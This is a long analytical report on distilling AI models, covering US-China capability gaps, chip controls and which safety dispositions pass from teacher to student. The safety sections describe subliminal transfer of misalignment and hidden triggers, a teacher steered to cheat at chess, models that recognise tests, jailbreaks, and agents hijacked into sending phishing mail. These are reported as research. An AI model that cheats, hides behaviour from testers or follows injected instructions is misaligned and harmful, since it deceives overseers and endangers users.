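Computing power and the rate of algorithmic progress provide a rough test. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same level a year later with a sixth of the computation. Suppose two developers always have equally good methods, but one has $R$ times as much computing power. The other will reach its present level after

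$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln 6} \text{ years}$$

The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, which makes $R$ about 5.3 and the expected delay 11 months. Most measured delays are shorter, so something besides general algorithmic progress must have helped Chinese developers. How much remains to be explained depends on the estimate of the delay:

| Delay | Efficiency gained in that time | Remaining part of the 5.3-fold difference |
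|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 4 months | 1.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 8 months | 3.3-fold | 1.6-fold |

If the delay is three or four months, distillation could be the main reason, provided it accounts for most of the remainder. If the delay is eight months, as the US government's testing centre found, even the whole remainder would be smaller than the gain from algorithms. Some of the remainder must also come from other sources, such as better engineering or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. National shares are also a crude measure, because companies use much of their capacity to serve customers and run experiments.

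Comparing individual models leaves a larger remainder unexplained. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-5, and that Moonshot used $5.8 \times 10^{24}$, about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower on Epoch's index. If algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed sixfold each year, it accounts for a factor of 2.3 and leaves a factor of about five unexplained.

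However, Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and outsiders may often overestimate how much computation closed models take to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, in many cases far fewer. He also said that people tend to overestimate how much computation Anthropic's models use. If GPT-5 used a third as much as Epoch estimates, the unexplained factor falls from five to 1.6.

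Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. This favours the Chinese account, because a developer with good researchers can find many such improvements itself or take them from published papers. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and distillation lets a follower skip some of the experiments that use it. Estimates of algorithmic progress may also include some of the effect of distillation, because a model that learns from an earlier model's answers needs less computation to reach the same score.

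The history of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how much distillation has affected it. SCSP's chart shows the American lead on Epoch's index falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then growing to 9 by November 2025. Distillation alone can't easily explain why the lead tripled in a year when Chinese developers were still training on American outputs. But a new American method could have widened the lead while distillation kept it from growing further. SCSP, which wants the government to act against distillation, accepts that benchmark data cannot separate gains due to Chinese engineering from those due to distillation.

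Distillation probably helped narrow the gap, especially for abilities that American models had first, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it was the main cause. Sequoia Capital makes the more defensible claim that distillation may account for a small share of a Chinese model's total ability but a meaningful share of its lead over American open models.

### Can a follower overtake the leader?

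A developer that only copies the leader's models will always be behind the leader. If the leader gains $g$ points a month and a follower needs $d$ months to turn a new model's outputs into its own release, the follower will be $g \times d$ points behind even if it copies perfectly. Epoch's averages of 8 points and four months suggest that $g$ is about 2. At that rate, a follower that needs three months would have to add 6 points through its own research to match the leader.

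This fits what has happened so far. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin drew a trend line through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that open models' delay would reach zero around 3 December. He doubted the forecast because the average delay across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind on Raschka's measure.

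Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It finds that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, but that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Dborin's example is a good reason to distrust such projections.

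A developer that distils can still overtake its teacher if it does enough work of its own, as Inkling did on several tests. Overtaking the whole frontier is harder, because the follower has to beat whichever closed model is currently best at each task. Lambert also suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed laboratories might pull further ahead by running RL directly on feedback from users, which a follower can't collect by querying the finished model.

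The follower would benefit if the leaders slowed down. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common capability limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. During such a pause, $g$ would be close to zero for released models. A follower that had not accepted the limits could catch up by distillation and then overtake the leaders through its own training.

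### The reward for building frontier models

Supporters of restrictions argue that distillation makes frontier research less profitable. An invented example shows how much revenue a developer could lose if open-weight models catch up sooner. Suppose a model is replaced after a year, and earns $1 billion a month until an open-weight model matches it and $300 million a month after that. It earns $9.2 billion in total if the open-weight model takes eight months to match it, but $6.4 billion, or 30% less, if that takes four months.

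If leading developers lose income to cheaper open models, distillation would be only part of the cause, since open models built without a teacher would also compete on price. Mozilla reports that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at 60% of the price. Lambert says that he and many others still pay for the most capable model. He thinks the long-term gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue attracts the investment that pays for the next model. If he is right, distillation could eventually slow progress at the frontier by reducing the leaders' income. Open developers need income too, however, and often give their models away.

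A shorter period of exclusive sales could also lead laboratories to release new models sooner to stay ahead, or to keep their best models for internal use so that nobody can distil them. Anthropic has unreleased models, but nothing it has published links them to distillation. In the 2024 paper on distilling OpenAI's o1, the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave followers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

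### Distillation and chip controls

Distillation weakens export controls to the extent that it gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of chips they cannot buy. Just Security lists it among Chinese responses to the controls, along with stockpiling chips, smuggling them and renting computing power abroad.

However, distillation replaces only a small part of the computing power a developer needs. Fine-tuning a model of Inkling's size on a million answers of 10,000 tokens takes about $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 0.02% of the computation for its pre-training. An RL run in which the model generates 300 billion tokens takes about 40 times as many operations as the fine-tuning. The developer then needs more chips to serve customers.

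Chinese companies' behaviour supports this. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asian data centres with Nvidia processors. Just Security cites a US official's statement that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Developers would have little reason to get chips in these ways if training on American models' answers could replace them. ByteDance is weaker evidence, since it has decided not to distil from outside models.

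The controls may be weaker than their supporters assume even without distillation. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations per second, could complete $10^{26}$ operations in about 58 days, and Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models needed fewer operations than that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and worries that agreements based on monitoring large clusters would miss dangerous training runs. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and not necessarily the largest.

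Chip limits still affect how much a developer can gain from the answers it collects, because the gain is greater with a larger base model and a longer RL run. On 16 November 2026, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The new limits should slow Chinese developers whether or not they distil, mainly by forcing them to train smaller models and run fewer experiments.

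## Which safety properties pass from teacher to student

Distillation may pass on a capability without the safety measures that accompany it. A company such as Anthropic trains its models to be honest, pursue certain goals and refuse dangerous requests, and these dispositions are part of the models' weights. It also adds protections outside the weights, such as filters on prompts and answers, and bans for abusive accounts. The model may also have dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, which these measures are meant to keep from users.

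### Filters and dangerous knowledge

Protections outside the teacher model, such as filters, do not pass to a student, because they are separate software and the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. The student's developer has to build its own.

A filter can still affect what a student learns, because an answer that the filter blocks cannot become training data. This may have happened with Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If Claude's filters blocked requests for help with attacks, Moonshot would have had few such answers to train on. But Moonshot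 may also have done less of its own training on cybersecurity, so the gap is weak evidence that filters limit what a student learns.

A student can learn dangerous knowledge directly from any teacher answer that contains it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that general scientific skills gained through distillation may also matter in fields related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

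### Subliminal learning

A teacher's dispositions can pass to a student through text unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the trait, they fine-tuned a student on the sequences. The student shared the teacher's base model but never saw the instruction about owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline did. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning.

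Cloud's group then fine-tuned teachers to be broadly misaligned, meaning the models behaved badly in many unrelated situations. These teachers also passed on their misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. A developer reading the training data would have seen nothing wrong.

The student usually needed the same base model as its teacher. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

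Cloud's group also proved a result that helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$ to them. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

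$$\eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

$$\Delta^\top(\eta\, J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's first training step therefore cannot move it away from the teacher, whatever the input, and moves it closer if their outputs differ.

An invented model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. The numbers it writes depend on $a+b$, and its preference for owls depends on $b$. Suppose the teacher's $b$ rises by 1, which also changes its numbers. To match those numbers, a student must raise $a+b$ by 1, and gradient descent does this by raising each weight by 0.5. The student therefore gains half of the teacher's added preference for owls. In a second model, whose numbers depend on $a-b$ instead, copying the same change raises $a$ by 0.5 and lowers $b$ by 0.5, so this student's preference for owls falls.

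The proof covers only the first training step from a shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof does not guarantee the direction of later steps, especially once the teacher has moved far from where it began. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) gives evidence that the alignment can last for many steps, based on a small network for handwritten digits.

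### Transfer between different models

Later experiments show that shared starting weights make transfer much stronger but are not necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small open models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. They measured the share of runs in which a student's preference for that animal was stronger than in every control run. Chance alone would rarely produce a share above 5%.

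| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in larger models. A Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student with the same base model named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student named them in only a few per cent.

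On-policy distillation may carry traits between different models more easily. When students wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's full probabilities, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. They had removed references to the preferred animal from the text, but the teacher's probabilities still covered words for it. Dropping animal names from the loss reduced transfer sharply, so a developer that filters only the text may miss much of the signal. These experiments used small models and harmless preferences. When students trained on numbers, the strongest transfer between different models often came after so much training that the students' general use of language got worse.

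Subliminal learning is more likely when a lab distils its own models, as DeepSeek does when it merges specialists, because the specialists and the student share a base model. Anthropic's models do not share a base model with Moonshot's.

### Paraphrases, skills and hidden triggers

A teacher can also pass on a preference through ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. One model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a second rechecked a sample. Fine-tuning another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. Preference for elephants and wolves rose by less than 3 points each, and there was no significant effect for owls.

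The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. A student trained on faithful paraphrases of claims such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies" still showed an 18.1-point increase in its preference for dolphins. Filtering by meaning therefore cannot reliably stop a trait from passing when teacher and student are the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated transfer through paraphrases with Llama 3.1 and traced it to a single direction in the model's internal states.

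Subliminal learning can also carry traits more complicated than a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with such names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In each case, the teacher and student shared a base model. Some effects were much weaker when the student learned from sampled words instead of probabilities.

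Critics argue that the effect is too fragile to matter much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes of that addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when its prompt began with the same standard instruction as its training data, but in 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of a small model, so the effect is not solely due to LoRA. Still, its sensitivity to such details makes it hard to predict in a commercial model.

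### How correct answers can change a student's choices

A third-party distiller usually wants useful answers, not lists of numbers, and its student usually has a different base model. Tang and Yen (2026) come closer to this situation in *Imprinting*. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to pursue its assigned objective even when people might be hurt, and another to avoid the harm. These two copies and the unmodified model then served as teachers, answering science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three teachers answered correctly, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

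They fine-tuned several students on these answers and tested them on business decisions in which the most effective option could hurt someone. The table shows how often two of the students avoided the harm.

| Student | Taught by harm-accepting model | Taught by unmodified model | Taught by harm-avoiding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

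The students therefore picked up some of their teacher's attitude to harm from correct answers to unrelated questions. The effect also appeared when the teachers only scored text that the students had written. The effect was weaker and less consistent with teachers based on a Mistral model. On two tests of whether students refuse harmful requests, the choice of teacher made no consistent difference.

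Much of the signal was in the about 2% of tokens where the two modified teachers would have chosen different next words. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap.

A student may also learn its teacher's identity from the teacher's style. For *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on LessWrong, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and dropped any that named a model or laboratory. Open models fine-tuned on the rest often began to call themselves GPT or Claude. Deleting every example that contains the word "Claude" may therefore not hide where the data came from. These results give some support to Microsoft's argument that a developer should know the source of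 its data.

Other bad habits pass to the student through examples that visibly contain them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, and about 1.2% of those left after filtering cheated on the task. Better filters could catch such visible cheating.

### Refusals before and after distillation

A student can stop refusing requests that it refused before distillation. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with the version DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The scores are the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests.

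| Test | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The distilled model was less safe than the original Llama model on every test. On the first and third tests, it was also less safe than its teacher, R1, so copying R1's behaviour can't fully explain the decline. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning itself damaged Llama's earlier safety training.

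Results for other R1 students are more mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six of them with their base models on questions in Chinese. The students refused less often on two measures, by 1.3 and 4.9 points, but their rate of harmful answers also fell, by 2.5 points. Refusal rates alone are therefore an incomplete measure of safety.

Newer work helps separate the teacher's influence from that of fine-tuning. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models that already had safety training, using harmless instructions and larger teachers from the same families. They formatted the training examples either as a chat, with the usual markers for user and assistant turns, or as plain text. For each student, the table shows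 how often harmful requests succeeded on the test where that student worsened most after distillation in the chat format.

| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

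Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers did about as much damage to Gemma and Qwen as distillation did. Much of the damage must therefore come from further training on data that contains no refusals. Distillation did more damage to LLaMA, so a teacher's probabilities can make the problem worse. The plain format did less damage in all three cases, but it also improved the students' usefulness less.

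Training a student on a teacher's refusals often works badly. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students fine-tuned on R1's safe answers still produced harmful ones. Some of R1's reasoning traces failed to identify a request as harmful, or included harmful details, even though the final answer was safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Attempts to get around o1-mini's safeguards succeeded only 3.1% of the time, but the paper suggests that distillation magnified such small weaknesses into notable failures in the students.

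Students may also copy the form of careful reasoning without learning to use it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined an eight-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. For some harmful requests, the first sentence of its reasoning determined whether it would refuse. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision more gradually. The paper names distillation as one possible cause of this difference, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

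A student can learn refusals from its teacher when a developer designs the training for that purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) used on-policy distillation from a teacher that refused almost every request. The students acquired the teacher's safety features without its tendency to refuse harmless requests.

### Using distillation to make removal last

The same loss can be useful when a developer wants a student to lack dangerous knowledge. Developers can suppress knowledge in a finished model through unlearning, extra training that stops the model from showing it. But the knowledge often remains in the weights, and a few steps of fine-tuning can bring it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distillation could prevent this.

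The researchers first trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean standing in for the unwanted knowledge. They trained a second model on English alone, then made the first model imitate it until the two gave nearly identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the first model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. But a student that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher. The first model relearned Korean faster because its weights still held traces of the language from its original training.

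The method also worked with imperfect teachers. Lee and colleagues used three standard unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled each result into a new model with random weights. The new models behaved much like their teachers but relearned Korean far more slowly. In a similar experiment that removed multiplication and division, the result was weaker when the unlearning method had worked poorly.

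Training a student from random weights is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues only partly scrambled the suppressed model's weights before distilling it back into itself:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. At $\alpha = 0$ the student starts as an exact copy, including the hidden knowledge, and a larger $\alpha$ destroys more of what the weights contain. At its strongest setting, the method produced a student that resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% as much computation as that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

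These results fit well with subliminal learning, because in both cases what the student ends up with depends strongly on its starting weights. The method is most useful to a developer that distils its own model. If an outsider fine-tunes an existing base model on Claude's answers, the resulting model keeps whatever dangerous knowledge the base model had. Lee and colleagues also got promising results on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, but their clearest comparisons come from very small models.

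### Are illicitly distilled models "unlikely to retain" safeguards?

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and this is true of filters and account bans. The Frontier Model Forum makes the stronger claim that distilled models learn "little, if any" of their source's safety training. The evidence on whether dispositions pass from teacher to student is more complicated.

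The studies of refusals partly support Anthropic. They show that students often become less safe even when the teacher's owner permits distillation and the data is harmless, so a developer that ignores the problem will probably release a less safe model. But those students lost refusals they already had, rather than failing to inherit the teacher's. An authorised student of Claude would also need the same extra safety work.

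The evidence on Kimi K3 is consistent with the claim. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out cyberattacks, and Moonshot probably did train it on text from earlier Claude models. However, the institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards for the comparison, so the test does not show how much safer those models' own dispositions are. It also cannot show whether Kimi K3 would have been safer without Claude's text.

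*Imprinting* provides evidence against the stronger version of the claim. Students of its harm-avoiding teacher, trained only on correct answers to technical questions, avoided harm more often than they had before distillation. A developer that distils a careful model might therefore acquire some of its caution without trying to. But Tang and Yen had deliberately exaggerated that teacher's caution, and nobody has shown the same effect for Claude.

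Researchers could test Anthropic's claim directly by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on Claude's answers and another on human answers to the same questions, then comparing how the two copies handle harmful requests. If the first copy came close to Claude's refusal rate without any safety training of its own, the claim would be wrong about refusals. If it refused no more often than the second, the claim would hold. Researchers should then give both copies the same safety training, since a responsible developer would do so before release.

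The student developer's own safety training may matter more than the teacher. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that a three-year-old trick for getting around safeguards worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max. Anthropic has accused the developers of all three models of distilling Claude, with DeepSeek accused of doing so on the smallest scale. One old trick is a very limited test, but it shows that an accusation of distillation is a poor guide to how well a model resists misuse.

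Safety training can also repair much of the damage. In the study of R1's students in Chinese, further safety training cut their rate of harmful answers from 3.1% to 1.6% and raised refusals above the base models' level. Tang and Yen's students became much less safe when fine-tuned on examples of safe answers, but training on pairs of better and worse answers worked well, raising harm avoidance in the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher from 28.1% to 65.5%. The student of the unmodified teacher reached 72.5% after the same training, so the harm-accepting teacher's influence had shrunk but not disappeared.

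## How to test a model trained on another model's outputs

Inferring that a student model is safe because its teacher passed safety tests requires several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful when the student comes from another company. A developer that hopes to skip some testing because it distilled a carefully tested model is relying on these assumptions.

### From the teacher's results to the student's safety

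The argument holds only if the teacher's tests measured something a student can learn, but published safety scores often describe a whole service, not just the model. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US testing centre, ran its refusal tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the companies' filters switched on. The good results therefore came partly from the filters, which a student does not inherit.

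The tests must also have caught whatever was wrong with the teacher. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Small tests miss problems too. CAISI's test of malicious cyber requests has 30 items. If a model complies with a fraction $f$ of such requests, its chance of refusing all 30 is

$$(1-f)^{30}$$

which is still 5% when $f$ is 9.5%. A perfect score therefore can't rule out that the model would comply with nearly one request in ten.

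The student also has to copy the teacher's safe behaviour, but distillation often weakens a student's refusals. *Imprinting* found that some caution can pass to the student through correct technical answers, but a developer can't assume this has happened without measuring it.

The rest of the student's training must not add dangers either. Its base model may contain information that the teacher would never give a user, and later reinforcement learning may teach it to cheat. Finally, people have to use the student under conditions similar to the teacher's. The owner of a closed teacher can monitor requests and close accounts, whereas anyone can download an open-weight student and remove its refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results for such models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them.

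A company that distils its own model, keeps the same filters and repeats its safety training has a much better case for relying on the teacher's safety results, though it still needs to check the student. The case is weakest for the Chinese models that most worry American officials. In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of these models' apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American ones, and that their behaviour and security can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. If both findings are right, the American models' safety results are a poor guide to the safety of the Chinese models trained on their outputs.

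### From the student's failure to the teacher

A student's failure is also weak evidence that its teacher has the same flaw. The cause could be the base model, a different teacher, the developer's own RL, a missing filter or the fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusals even when the training data doesn't come from another model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of students with an unsafe teacher fail a certain test, and so do 60% of students with a safe one. An investigator who put the chance of an unsafe teacher at 20% should raise it only to 25% after seeing one student fail:

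$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = 25\%$$

A rare failure would be more informative, especially if several students with different base models shared it and none of the base models had it before distillation. The investigator should then test the teacher directly.

### Benchmark answers that arrive through the teacher

A student can get a high score on a benchmark because its teacher was trained on the answers. In *Data Laundering* (2024), researchers deliberately trained a teacher on a benchmark's test questions, then used it to train a student on a different dataset. The student was never trained on the test questions itself. Even so, a two-layer version of BERT scored up to 75% on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions that should be far too hard for such a small model. Guessing would give about 25%, because each question has four options.

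The researchers then replaced the intermediate dataset with artificial, meaningless data. BERT and GPT-2 students still gained knowledge of the benchmark, which suggests that the data's format alone can transmit it. A developer who searches the student's training data for copied test questions could therefore find none, much as with subliminal learning.

The experiment shows that leakage through a teacher is possible, but not how common it is. The students were tiny and learned from the teacher's probabilities, which customers of closed models usually cannot get. Third-party distillers face a simpler risk. If their prompts include benchmark questions and the teacher has memorised the answers, its responses will put those answers directly into the student's training data.

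Testers can look for leakage by comparing a public test with a private one of equal difficulty. If a student has seen a fraction $c$ of the public questions and always gets those right, its public score is

$$s_{\text{public}} = c + (1-c)\,s_{\text{private}}$$

A student that scores 60% on the public test and 50% on the private one would have seen about 20% of the public questions if the two tests were equally hard, which they rarely are.

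In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, against 90.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but only 41.7% on CAISI's private PortBench, where Opus scored 60.7%. Leakage could explain this pattern, but so could the difference between short science questions and long programming tasks. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus on two public hacking tests, 21.4% to 38.1% and 39.3% to 48.4%. And because both models scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, that test had little room to show a difference between them. Nobody has shown how much of the gap between public and private results comes from contaminated teachers.

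### Borrowed fluency and borrowed caution

A student can also sound more capable than it is. In the 2023 imitation study, crowd workers mistook a student's imitation of ChatGPT's style for ChatGPT's knowledge. In a safety test, this can make a student look more dangerous than it is, because its answer to a question about a pathogen may sound like an expert's but be wrong. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, not whether the details are correct, so experts would have to check the answers before anyone could call the model a capable assistant.

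In its cyber tests, CAISI measures whether a model complies separately from how much request-relevant detail its answer contains. For GLM-5.2, the most effective public jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals) tended to reduce that detail, which recording only refusals would have missed.

A student's caution may be just as superficial. Teachers' reasoning traces sometimes include remarks about risk or a suspicion that the request is a test. A student trained on these traces may learn to write such remarks without acting on them. A tester who reads "this could be an evaluation" then cannot tell whether the student behaves differently in tests or is repeating a familiar phrase. No published study seems to have traced such remarks from a teacher to a student and checked whether they affect the student's behavior.

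A tester with access to the weights could check whether the student's remark that it may be in a test affects its behavior by deleting the remark from a trace and letting the student continue. If the student gives harmful help in 20% of runs with or without the remark, the remark has no effect. If deleting it raises the rate from 5% to 20%, the student behaves better after writing the remark, and the 5% is a bad estimate of how it will behave in real use.

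### Official tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

Government institutes have repeatedly tested models whose developers stand accused of distilling American ones. The table starts with the newest results.

| Published | Model | Ability | Safeguards, security or bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Completed an attack on a small simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts (Claude Mythos 5: 2 of 10) | Refused none of the cyber tasks |
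| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Scored 32% at developing exploits; ran its own code on the target in 0 of 41 tasks (best models: 20 of 41) | Attempted exploits and attacks when asked |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind American models on nine benchmarks | Not reported |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 83.8% on GPQA (GPT-5: 86.9%) but 40.0% on Cybench, a hacking test (GPT-5: 73.5%) | Agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
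| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak (American models: 8%) |

On 9 December, Martin (2026) reported the newest test, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither model broke into the institute's most difficult network. The networks had no active defenders, and there were so few attempts that the small differences could be due to chance. But the result supersedes the July assessment, in which Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models. If filters on American models kept attack techniques out of Kimi K3's training data, they did not stop its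 successor from catching up with Mythos.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In a simulated network attack, the model got only about halfway on average but completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so average progress can understate what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly.

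When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it took precautions that testers of any derived model could copy. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the model on its own servers, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA score to check its setup. The setup can change scores considerably. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

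Test results can also depend on the language of the prompts. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the model was about as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528 in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. A tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship.

The oldest evaluation in the table, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working. It reported that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. But when CAISI tried 31 public attacks on GLM-5.2, using emails, calendar entries and documents, none succeeded. Chinese models can therefore differ greatly in security, so a tester cannot assume that one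 model's result applies to another.

GLM-5.2's refusals varied more with the task. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but when CAISI gave it ten exploit-development tasks with up to 300 turns each, it never refused. A test limited to short conversations would have made its safeguards look much stronger than they were.

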